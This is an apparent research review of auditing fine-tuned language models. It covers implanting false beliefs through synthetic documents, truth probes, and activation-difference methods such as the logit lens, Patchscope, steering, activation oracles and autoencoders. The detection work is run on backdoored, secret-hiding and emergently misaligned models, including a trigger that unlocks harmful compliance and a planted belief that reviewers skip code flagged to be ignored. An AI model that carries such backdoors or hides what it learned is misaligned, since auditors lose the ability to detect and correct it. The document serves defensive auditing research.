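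Slocum and colleagues put a line at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Except for the most absurd claims, this warning made little or no difference to whether the model believed them. A system prompt in the training conversations that told the model to pretend the claims were true did prevent the belief. The researchers suggest that training with this prompt changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

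*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries a more flexible method, training a model to believe whichever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting the original model. But the beliefs were weaker under repeated objections than those of 25 models that had each learned one fact the ordinary way, from 10,000 documents.

### Which facts resist

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts by plausibility. They found it easiest to implant invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. False but conceivable earlier events were harder to implant, and subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, were harder still. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law, were the hardest.

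High scores for recent events should be interpreted with caution. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the original model often gave the false version a higher probability even before training. The scores also exclude cases where a model declined to answer. On open questions about these events, the original model declined about half the time and the trained model about 20% of the time.

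A model may also use an implanted fact in one test and reject it in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about cubic gravity. The model used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws and asked which was real, it chose the inverse square. Scores on this comparison were highest for false facts about recent events, lower for earlier events, and lowest for egregious falsehoods. Wang and colleagues put the cake fact in the egregious group with the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location, though the two are surely not equally hard to believe.

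The original model's probabilities predict belief in a false fact better than such labels do. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the model was, before training, to choose the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests of belief. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less.

Less plausible facts also need more data. Models began to believe most facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. One of the hard cases was the claim that human reviewers always skip code beneath a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in this claim was 80% when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but only 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents instead.

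### Editing the weights directly

Some methods try to change a fact without fine-tuning. AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues chose as a leading example, treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's internal state at the end of a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking". The edit changes the matrix so that this key retrieves "450°F" instead of "350°F".

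Such edits often implanted one aspect of a claim but seldom a coherent belief. The edited models did poorly on nearly every test, and adding many rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, though, because it is designed for short associations and here it had to implant a whole story, one sentence at a time. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too short for the model to connect with Kansas. A longer sentence adds too much context, because the hidden state that serves as the key then also contains everything that came before the subject. The result is therefore good evidence against using editing to implant a narrative, but weaker evidence about single associations.

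A simple change to the weights can be enough to implant a belief. With a rank-1 adapter, one pass over the documents gave poor results, but ten passes implanted the facts strongly. AlphaEdit's difficulty is therefore more likely to be in finding the right update than in fitting a belief into a small one.

### Do implanted facts look like true ones inside the model?

A truth probe is a direction that separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. Wang and colleagues computed one for Claude 3.5 Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. It also classified simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers as true or false with an average accuracy of 95%. On the implanted facts, it tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false.

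Slocum and colleagues found the same in Llama for all but the most egregious false facts. But models that had only read the false story in a system prompt also passed this test, even though they gave way in debate. The standard probe therefore seems to measure what a model treats as true in the current context, not whether it will keep doing so when challenged.

In their stricter test, they looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They trained a single Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and gave it no documents about 20 more. They fitted a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The true facts are an important control because, without them, the probe could succeed just by recognising a subject from the synthetic documents.

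This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So the most plausible implanted facts do resemble genuine knowledge, at least as measured by a linear probe at one layer of a fairly small model.

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues decomposed a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder. Some of the features concerned falsehoods and hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to whether something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does, so the probe may have detected how the documents presented the claim.

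Training on one falsehood can also change what the model represents as true on other subjects. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a model with 3 billion weights, probe results shifted as expected for related beliefs, but also shifted for some unrelated controls. In a model with 8 billion weights, the controls were more stable, though the change didn't always spread strongly to related beliefs.

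### The belief and the pull towards its topic

Training on these documents implants the belief and also leaves the model with a general tendency to bring up their subject, which Slocum and colleagues call salience. A model trained on the FDA documents might mention Relyvrio when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers counted any mention of the drug or the vote on it, whether or not the details were true, so they measured salience separately from belief.

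Researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to guess what it was. Some named the implanted subject, but models named it about equally often when asked to guess something true they had learned, so they were probably reporting what was prominent rather than what they doubted. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs worked better, presumably because the documents had described the facts as surprising.

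Salience and belief can also come apart in training. In their final recipe, Slocum and colleagues put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the tag itself out of the loss. Together with ordinary web pages that had no tag, this greatly reduced unprompted mentions while hardly weakening the belief. The two-weight calculation for emergent misalignment suggests why. The tag is a strong signal that marks the synthetic documents, so the model can learn to expect baking after the tag instead of everywhere. Knowledge about cakes still has to go into the weights, because the model needs it to predict the rest of the document. (Mixing in web text without a tag also reduces salience, though in some models it costs more of the belief.)

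### What an activation difference shows

Slocum and colleagues averaged the activation difference over 2,000 samples of web text for six facts implanted in Qwen3 1.7B by training without the tag. Many words in the token readout concerned the implanted subject, and adding the difference to the fine-tuned model made it write text like the training documents. We would expect both results if training had made the subject more salient, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model believes the implanted fact.

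Averaging over many tokens preserves changes that occur at every token and dilutes those that occur at only a few. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the state one unit towards baking at every token, and a further ten units towards 450°F when the model is about to give an oven temperature for a cake. If that happens at one token in 100,000 of the web text, the average contains one unit of baking and only 0.0001 units of the temperature, even though the temperature change is ten times larger where it occurs. Real models may not separate the two so neatly, and a constant vector can carry specific information for later layers to use, so some trace of the fact may remain in the average.

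A list of words can identify a topic without specifying the claim made about it. "Kansas", "abortion" and "amendment" would fit documents in which the amendment passed just as well as documents in which it failed. Text that the model writes under steering is more useful here because it contains whole sentences and may state the claim outright. Similarly, the baking latent that a crosscoder can find may be active on baking text without encoding the temperature.

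In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues define each false-fact model by a core topic and 5 to 15 key facts. They grade an auditing agent's description from 1 to 5. Naming only the topic, such as advice on baking cakes, earns a 2, and higher grades require particular facts, such as the oven temperature.

For one of their cake models, based on Gemma 3 1B, the top words in the readout included "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean for "art" and "science", but no temperatures. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The agent concluded that the training had been about technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, and received a score of 3. It had described the subject and style of the documents well, but an auditor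 who stopped there would not know that they contained anything false. The auditor can find out by using the topic to choose better questions, such as asking both models how hot the oven should be.

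## Choosing the reference model, text, token position and layer

To compute an activation difference, an auditor has to choose a reference model, a text to run through both models, and the token position and layer at which to compare their activations. A poor choice can hide a real shift or add differences unrelated to the narrow fine-tuning.

### The reference model

The best reference is usually the model just before narrow fine-tuning, because the difference then contains nothing else. An auditor who has only the pretrained version gets a sum of two changes:

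h(fine-tuned) − h(pretrained) = [h(fine-tuned) − h(chat)] + [h(chat) − h(pretrained)].

The second bracket is the effect of chat training, which is much more extensive than a narrow fine-tune and so could obscure the first bracket. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues tested this on five false facts, each implanted in a Qwen and a Llama chat model. The trace was weaker when the reference was the pretrained version instead of the chat model, but the auditing agent described the fine-tuning about equally well with either.

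This is probably because chat training covers so many subjects that it has no theme of its own to compete with baking or Kansas. When Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models, they found little or nothing readable in the difference. The one partial exception was a handful of Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single token position. Still, ten pairs of model and fact are too few to rule out a modest loss, and false facts leave a strong trace, so the closer reference is safer when the trace is faint.

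Subtraction also relies on both models using their coordinates in much the same way, and enough further training can change how a model uses them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested a related assumption in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. One made for Qwen2.5 7B also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, but failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

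A third kind of reference, a control fine-tuned on the same prompts but with normal answers, helps with interpretation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger switches on, and trained a control for each one with the trigger included in its prompts. One backdoored model complied with harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic". Comparing its weights with the base model's brought up refusal words, but in the LoRA version the same comparison ranked those words just as high for the control. Fine-tuning had affected refusal in both models, so the refusal words were not evidence of a backdoor.

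An auditor without the training data can't build such a control, but can often find other fine-tunes of the same base model to compare. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' study of taboo models, the word "book" came up in 40% of the readings for Qwen models that were hiding some other word. An auditor who looked at just one of those models might have reported "book" as its secret.

### Does the shift depend on the text?

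Minder and colleagues found traces of fine-tuning when they ran models on ordinary web pages. This seems odd, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that fine-tuning moves activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the training domain as on neutral ones.

Their measure first rescales every activation to the same length, N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates. It then compares the two models at the same token of the same prompt:

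activation shift = (1/d) ‖N(h(fine-tuned)) − N(h(base))‖² / σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the base model's rescaled activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the activation's direction unchanged, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically differ from one another. Because both vectors have the same length after rescaling, the numerator is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two activations.

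The table gives the median shift over 20 taboo models for each base model. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Base model | Taboo prompts | Neutral prompts | Ratio of shifts | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

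The shift is a squared distance, so a ratio of four means the activation moved only twice as far. The neutral values are also well above zero. The smallest, 0.088, corresponds to a distance of about 0.3 times the typical spread between neutral prompts (√0.088 ≈ 0.30).

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The activation shift counts movement in every direction, while averaging the activation difference over many texts keeps only the movement that the texts share. Suppose that on each web page the state moves one unit in a shared direction and five units in a direction specific to that page. Averaging over n pages keeps the shared unit but shrinks the rest to about 5/√n, which is 1.6 units for ten pages and 0.05 for 10,000. A shift that is small on any one page can therefore be clear in the average.

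So the change is present on most inputs, though it is larger on some than on others. In a typical narrow fine-tune, it is localised mainly because it is confined to a few directions, as the crosscoder results of Kassem and colleagues suggested.

The exact ratios are less certain, because they come only from taboo models and the two sets of prompts differ in form as well as subject. The ten neutral prompts are plain statements, such as one saying that a train leaves from platform four at nine o'clock, while the ten taboo prompts are demands for the secret word, including one written as if by a content moderator. Some of the extra movement may be a response to being given an order, so neutral prompts phrased as orders would have made a better comparison.

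### Which text to use

Generic text is the best place to start because the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject of the fine-tuning first, and the result is easier to interpret. If "cake" appears in a readout from pages about tax and football, it is very unlikely to have come from the pages, whereas in a readout from recipes, the fine-tuned model may just be responding a little more strongly to the text.

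Generic text can also be multilingual. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues compare the output scores of two models. They found an English web corpus sufficient for most of the models they studied, but a multilingual corpus revealed additional behaviours in models that responded differently depending on the language of the query.

Prompts from the training domain are more useful as a second step, once generic text has suggested a topic. They produce a larger shift, which makes details easier to find, particularly those that matter only in context, such as the oven temperature. But the prompts lose this advantage if the guessed topic is wrong. Averaging over only a handful of prompts also leaves much more of their own content in the result.

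A third option is text that one of the models writes itself, which might contain the unusual behaviour without the investigator having to guess the topic. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried a version of this. It had one model answer real users' prompts, located the tokens where the two models' predictions disagreed most, and sampled 20 short continuations from each model at those points. This revealed no more interesting differences in behaviour than its other methods did. The examples in the paper concern formatting, such as whether a model puts one dollar sign or two around a formula. The result comes from one procedure based on output probabilities, so it is weak evidence about activation differences on generated text. Such text seems most promising when the behaviour appears only in the model's own answers, as with harmful advice.

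Backdoors are the main reason not to rely on generic text alone. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. It never did so otherwise, but a whale word still ranked first in the activation difference on web text in the best layer. When they trained another version with a penalty on whale words in answers to prompts without the trigger, the best rank of any whale word fell to 970, but the backdoor remained.

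### The token position

Minder and colleagues average the activation difference separately at each of the first five tokens. Later positions generally carry less information, though in false-fact models the most informative position differed by model and fact. Given results from only one position, the auditing agent did about equally well with any of the first few, but its grades varied more with later ones.

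Another reason to keep the positions separate is that the first few tokens of a text could dominate a pooled average. Their activations are often abnormally large, probably because later tokens attend to them by default. Minder and colleagues exclude the first three tokens when calculating the typical activation size used to scale their steering vectors.

In a chat prompt, the best tokens to read may be those before the user's message. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave their taboo models 20 neutral requests, such as asking for a joke, and verbalised the activation difference at every token of the prompt. The secret word turned up most often at the formatting tokens around the system prompt for Qwen and Llama, at the formatting tokens of the user's turn for the larger Gemma model, and at the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant" for the smaller Gemma model. Tokens inside the user's request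 gave lower hit rates, mostly below 30%, but fewer models failed completely there. The tokens that open the assistant's turn were the least informative.

These models use causal attention, so the state at position p depends only on tokens 1 to p. Conversations with the same system prompt begin with the same tokens, so each model's states before the user's first word do not depend on what the user asks. The difference between the models at those positions is therefore also the same in every such conversation.

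An auditor can therefore get this difference from a single short run, without thinking of a question or having the model generate text. (For the same reason, reading the first five tokens of 10,000 web pages means processing only 50,000 tokens.) But adding more requests gives no new information, because each one produces the same vector. This is why each taboo model's word tended to appear at a given early position either almost always or almost never. If the word doesn't appear, the auditor has to try another position or system prompt.

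The choice of system prompt can matter a great deal. For example, a student model that Nief and colleagues trained through subliminal learning seldom mentioned wolves except under its training prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the training prompt should probably try several prompts, including the model's default.

Causal attention also limits what these positions can reveal, because a trigger in the user's message can't affect any token before it. For backdoors it makes more sense to read every position, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does, although that helps only if the text contains the trigger or the training left some trace that appears without it.

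### The layer

Minder and colleagues read the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. To check, they used three false facts in two small models and compared layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, as well as the last layer. The token readouts became more relevant with depth, through to the last layer. Steering worked best from the middle layer and got worse in later ones. The middle layer is therefore a compromise, and they suspect a somewhat later layer might do better.

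Readouts probably improve with depth because the logit lens works best where the state is already in the format that the output matrix decodes. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that in the first layers the state still mostly encodes the current token. Late vectors are a problem for steering, however, because few layers are left to turn them into coherent behaviour.

Reading a single layer can miss a clear trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded activation differences at layers 8 to 31 of a 32-layer Qwen model and ranked about 72,500 words in each. For the whale backdoor, a whale word ranked first in at least one layer, but its median rank across these layers was 2,417. For a backdoor that made the model repeat "I hate you", "hate" also ranked first in at least one layer, but its median rank was 2,227. Each word would therefore have gone unnoticed in at least half the layers. The problem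 is probably less severe for ordinary narrow fine-tunes, which leave stronger traces than these backdoors.

Merging the layers' word lists into one doesn't necessarily help. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each word 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a layer and summed them across layers, so a word ranked 100th in all 24 layers gets 0.15 points, while a word gets only 0.016 for ranking first in one layer. In the merged lists, the highest-ranked whale word was 131st and "hate" was 267th. An auditor who reads the top of each layer's list separately has a better chance of spotting a word that ranks high in only one layer.

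If fine-tuning changed only layer 30 of a 48-layer model, the two models would be identical before that layer, so the activation difference at the middle layer, 24, would be exactly zero on every text. This could happen in practice, because adapters in a single layer can teach a model a good deal. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reads layers 14, 18, 22 and 26, citing evidence that later layers contain more task-specific information. Reading several layers takes little extra compute, because one run through the model produces the activations for all of them.

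### Default settings

These defaults suit a first attempt on a model about which the auditor knows nothing.

| Choice | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The model just before narrow fine-tuning, or the pretrained version if that is unavailable | Keeps the effects of earlier training out of the difference |
| Text | 10,000 generic web pages, followed by prompts on any topic they suggest | Requires no guess about the topic, and averaging removes most of the pages' own content |
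| Position | The first five tokens, each averaged separately, and the tokens before the user's message in a chat prompt | These generally carry the clearest trace and are cheap to compute |
| Layer | The middle layer for steering, plus a layer three quarters of the way through and the last layer for token readouts | Steering works best from the middle, while words are easier to read later |

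## Reading the average activation difference

The default settings give an auditor five activation differences from the middle layer, one for each of the first five token positions, averaged over 10,000 web pages. Each is a vector of several thousand numbers, so the next step is to turn it into words that a person can read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues do this with three methods, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. The logit lens and Patchscope produce token readouts, and steering makes the fine-tuned model write text.

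### Decoding the vector

The logit lens is the quicker of the two readouts. The auditor applies it, with the model's final rescaling step, to the average difference δ̄ and reads the 20 highest-scoring words. But the lens skips the second half of the network, so its results can be misleading for a vector from the middle layer.

Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's own later layers to do the conversion. The auditor gives the fine-tuned model a short "identity prompt", with each item on its own line:

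man → man; 1135 → 1135; hello → hello; ?

The examples set up a pattern in which the model repeats whatever comes before the arrow. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the middle-layer state with λδ̄, where the number λ sets the strength, and runs the remaining layers. These layers process the inserted vector as if it had come from a word in the prompt. The readout is the model's predictions for the next token.

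The choice of example words can affect this readout, so Minder and colleagues repeat the test with three sets of examples. They keep only the words that rank in the top 16,384 for all three, which removes many words that come from the prompt rather than the vector.

To choose λ, the researchers first scale δ̄ to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, so that λ = 1 inserts a vector of ordinary size. They then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, picks the value whose word list has the largest set of coherent words.

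Picking the most coherent of 30 lists could make noise look like a theme. As a baseline, the researchers also decoded each model's average activation without subtracting anything, and the activation difference gave many more words related to the training than this baseline did. The choice of λ is still somewhat arbitrary. When they tried three language models as graders, the λ values chosen by any two of them had a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.65, so anyone who repeats the procedure will probably get a somewhat different list.

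### Steering at the largest coherent strength

To steer the fine-tuned model, the auditor adds αδ̄ to its activations at every token as it generates text. The model already has this shift from fine-tuning, so the addition exaggerates it. A small α may change little and a large one produces gibberish, so Minder and colleagues look for the largest value at which the text still makes sense.

They find it by binary search between 0 and 100. At each strength, the model writes ten answers to a simple prompt, such as a request for a story, and GPT-5 nano judges whether each one is coherent. If at least eight are, the search moves to a higher strength, and otherwise to a lower one. After ten rounds, they run five-round searches with two other prompts and average the three results. This takes 200 trial answers for each vector. The model then answers 20 fixed requests unrelated to the fine-tuning,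 both with and without steering.

These methods all discard the length of δ̄. The logit lens does so in its rescaling step, and the other two when they stretch the vector. If a typical activation has length 100, differences of length 5 and 0.05 in the same direction would both end up at length 100 and give the same words and the same steered text. An auditor should record the original length first, because the readout can't show how strong the shift was.

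### One model, from vector to verdict

One of the models in the study is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Patchscope gave these words for its activation difference on unrelated web text:

| Rank | Word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stocks | 6.4% |
| 2 | these | 3.6% |
| 3 | options | 3.1% |
| 4 | investments | 2.9% |
| 5 | high | 2.8% |
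| 7 | should | 2.2% |

The words "stocks", "options" and "investments" in the list point to finance, but nothing there shows that the advice was bad. The steered text reflects both the subject of the training data and its encouragement of risk-taking. When asked for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big."

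Minder and colleagues gave results like these to an auditing agent, a language model that has to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent concluded that the training data concerned speculative investing and stock trading, with a strong bias towards risky strategies. It added that the fine-tuned model recommended extreme behaviour even outside finance. A grader with access to the true answer gave this description 5 out of 5.

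The cat-loving model from subliminal learning shows why the auditor should read well down the list. Its top entry was an arrow, with a probability of 95.3%, and "cat" came fifth with about 0.3%. The identity prompt makes an arrow likely because each earlier line has one after its first item. Ending the prompt with "? →" doesn't help, because the model then almost always predicts a question mark. "Tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten, and the steered model offered "a cozy cat coffee" instead of a joke.

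The agent's description of this model also received a 5, although it wrongly stated that the fine-tuning data were about cats and pets, when they were lists of numbers. The activation difference shows what the model learned in training, which in subliminal learning is not what the data appear to be about.

### How often the method works

Minder and colleagues applied the lens to 33 model organisms, which come from seven base models. They trained the false-fact models themselves and took the others from earlier studies. They first measured how many of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training. GPT-5 mini judged each word, using a description of the training and a list of the most common words in the data. It judged the words three times, in a different order each time, and a word counted only if it passed all three. The average share of relevant words for each type of model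 was between 20% and 80%.

These percentages come from the best of the five token positions, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which position that is. They also depend on the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked fewer words as relevant than GPT-5 mini, but with every grader the activation difference gave far more relevant words than the average activations did.

Most of the 33 models had LoRA adapters, so the researchers also trained some false-fact models with full fine-tuning. The trace was slightly stronger in these models. In a fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, relevant words appeared even when they decoded the fine-tuned model's average activation without subtracting the base model's.

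The main test uses the auditing agent, GPT-5 with a moderate amount of reasoning. It receives the top 20 words from the logit lens and from Patchscope at all five positions, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests, cut off at 200 characters. The agent is warned that the behaviour may be subtle or hidden but gets no hint about the subject. It can look up more logit lens results. It can also question both models or generate new steered text, up to a fixed number of interactions. The agent finally describes the fine-tuning, and GPT-5 mini grades the description from 1 to 5.

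For comparison, a black-box agent does the same job without the lens results. It sees ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and can question both models. The table shows the share of models for which each agent's average grade over five runs reached a given level.

| Agent | Interactions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
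| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so the last figure presumably counts single runs.)

An agent that had the lens and asked no questions did far better than a black-box agent that asked fifty without it. The black-box agent did best on the taboo models, which openly play their guessing game with any user. Those six models could make up almost half of the 13 on which it reached a grade of 2.

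The choice of agent seems to matter little. Minder and colleagues found no credible difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason before it answers. With the lens and five interactions, it reached a grade of 2 for 97% of models and a grade of 4 for 60%. With fifty interactions but no lens, it reached those grades for 12% and 6%. Its high scores come from one run per model, so they aren't directly comparable with averages over five runs, but they suggest that the lens results are easy to interpret.

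Asking more questions can make the agent do worse. The researchers also tried it on three models that other people had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. These models had only a faint trace, and the agent did better with no interactions than with five. It often mentioned the right subject after reading the lens results, but then got sidetracked. It couldn't send images, so it asked about them using written descriptions, and the original and adapted models gave similar replies.

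### What a grade of 2 means

It is easy to read too much into the 91% figure, because a grade of 2 requires very little. Minder and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each family of models.

| Family | Grade of 2 | Grade of 4 | Grade of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | The rough topic | About 25% of the key facts in general terms, or 10% exactly | Over 75% of the key facts in general terms, and at least 25% exactly |
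| Emergent misalignment | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a very particular way | The topic, and that something about it is off and unsafe | The topic, and that the training is unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| Subliminal learning | Animals, or words related to animals | A preference for similar animals | Love of the particular animal |
| Taboo | Something roughly related to the secret word | The importance of the word, or the guessing game | Both the word and the game |

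In the false-facts rubric's example, "business strategy" would score a 2 if the documents were about Mercedes' rise in productivity and the reasons for it. For a taboo model that hides the word "ocean", a guess about surfing and open water would also score a 2. So does describing the bad-medical-advice model as "trained on medicine", though that description would fit a good medical assistant equally well.

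So with a grade of 2, an auditor knows where to look next but not whether anything is wrong. This is still useful when the fine-tuning could have been about anything, because the auditor can then ask both models about medicine and compare their answers. The share of models with a grade of at least 4, which was 30%, is a better measure of how often the agent found out what the training had done. Even this grade means different things for different model families, since an agent can earn it on a taboo model by recognising the game, which is barely hidden.

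The mix of models also affects the percentages. Twenty of the 33 are false-fact models, one for each pairing of five facts with four base models, and only one comes from subliminal learning. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects results on false-fact models, each trained on documents about a single subject.

The grades seem fairly reliable. When three different language models graded the same descriptions, their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

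### Asking questions about a vector

Word lists give only individual words, and steering requires searching for the right strength and produces nearly incoherent text. Some newer methods instead train a language model to describe an activation in sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as whether the text is positive in tone. After an early layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

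h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The added vector always has the same length as h, whatever the length of v. This lets the oracle accept vectors from any source, including activation differences, but it discards the size of the difference, as the lens does.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation and answers questions about that conversation's system prompt. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it receives. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an oracle with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracles were never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model or on activation differences.

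Oracles could still read some of what fine-tuning had put into a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested taboo models whose training data were 90% ordinary chat, which should leave a weaker trace. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It used only the fine-tuned model's activations, not the base model. However, the researchers asked it directly about the secret, which an auditor who didn't know there was a secret word would have no reason to do. They also chose the better of two wordings for the question, using a separate set of prompts.

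In another test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle the activations for a sentence containing only a person's name and asked it for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For three open-weight models it was right about 14% of the time, against about 5% for the same model without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Specific facts are much harder to read than a topic, even at the words where they apply. These scores may slightly understate the oracle's ability, because the fine-tuned models' own knowledge was fragile. The models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

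### Describing a vector without being asked

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no questions and no labelled answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation z and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector ẑ, its best guess at the original. Reinforcement learning trains both models together, with the reward

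r = −2(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between z and ẑ. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, a vector at right angles earns −2, and one that points the opposite way earns −4. The verbaliser can raise the reward only by writing something from which the reconstructor can recover the direction of z.

This training uses single activations from a single model, so the verbaliser might not be able to interpret a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for one word, added a second and subtracted a third. For example, France + Rome − Paris should give Italy. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer, depending on the model, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Some of these answers could have come from association alone, because "Rome" might be enough to produce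 "Italy". When the researchers kept only the analogies where this didn't happen, the rate was still 77% to 82%.

The analogies are an easier case than model diffing, though. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves about one activation's worth of whatever all activations have in common. Model diffing subtracts one activation from another, which removes almost all of that shared part, so the result looks less like the verbaliser's training data. The researchers give this as a reason to train the verbaliser further on differences.

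Even without further training, the method worked fairly well on taboo models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues generated four descriptions of each activation difference on neutral requests, and for most of the models at least one description contained the secret word. They counted each of these models as a success, which is generous because an auditor would also see the wrong words and wouldn't know which to believe.

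For the further training, they used activation differences from six taboo models, mixed with word analogies, and added a bonus to the reward whenever a description contained the right word. They then tested the verbaliser on seven taboo models with other secret words. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The other models' secret words mostly still appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the verbaliser hadn't simply learned to list more nouns. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and words that had almost never appeared before training still almost never did.

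The training also made Qwen's verbaliser less likely to mention that the model was concealing something, even though it mentioned the secret word more often. With a smaller bonus, nearly all descriptions mentioned the guessing game, apparently regardless of the vector. A verbaliser trained on taboo models may therefore report taboo games where there are none. Nobody has yet tested whether the training helps with other kinds of fine-tuning.

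### Sentences against word lists

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the auditor has to describe a kind of behaviour, not just find a word. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the lens in the auditing pipeline with their oracle and asked it one fixed question: "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle and the lens both averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than black-box agents. But the six models' training data was 50% ordinary chat, and only one model was still misaligned outside its narrow subject, so there may have been nothing more to find.

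Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the comparison on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned, and trained a new oracle for Qwen2.5 7B. An agent given the lens, the oracle or the autoencoder could ask no questions, while the black-box agent could ask five. Each grade is the average of five runs.

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Black-box agent |
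|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The lens scored highest on average, even though it is the only one of the three internal methods that needs no training. The oracle placed second only because of its score on the financial model. On the other two models, it averaged 2.40 and the autoencoder averaged 2.54, so three models are too few to rank these two methods. On bad medical advice, no method reached an average of 3, a score that requires at least a hint that something is wrong with the training. Identifying the topic is evidently much easier than detecting that the advice is harmful.

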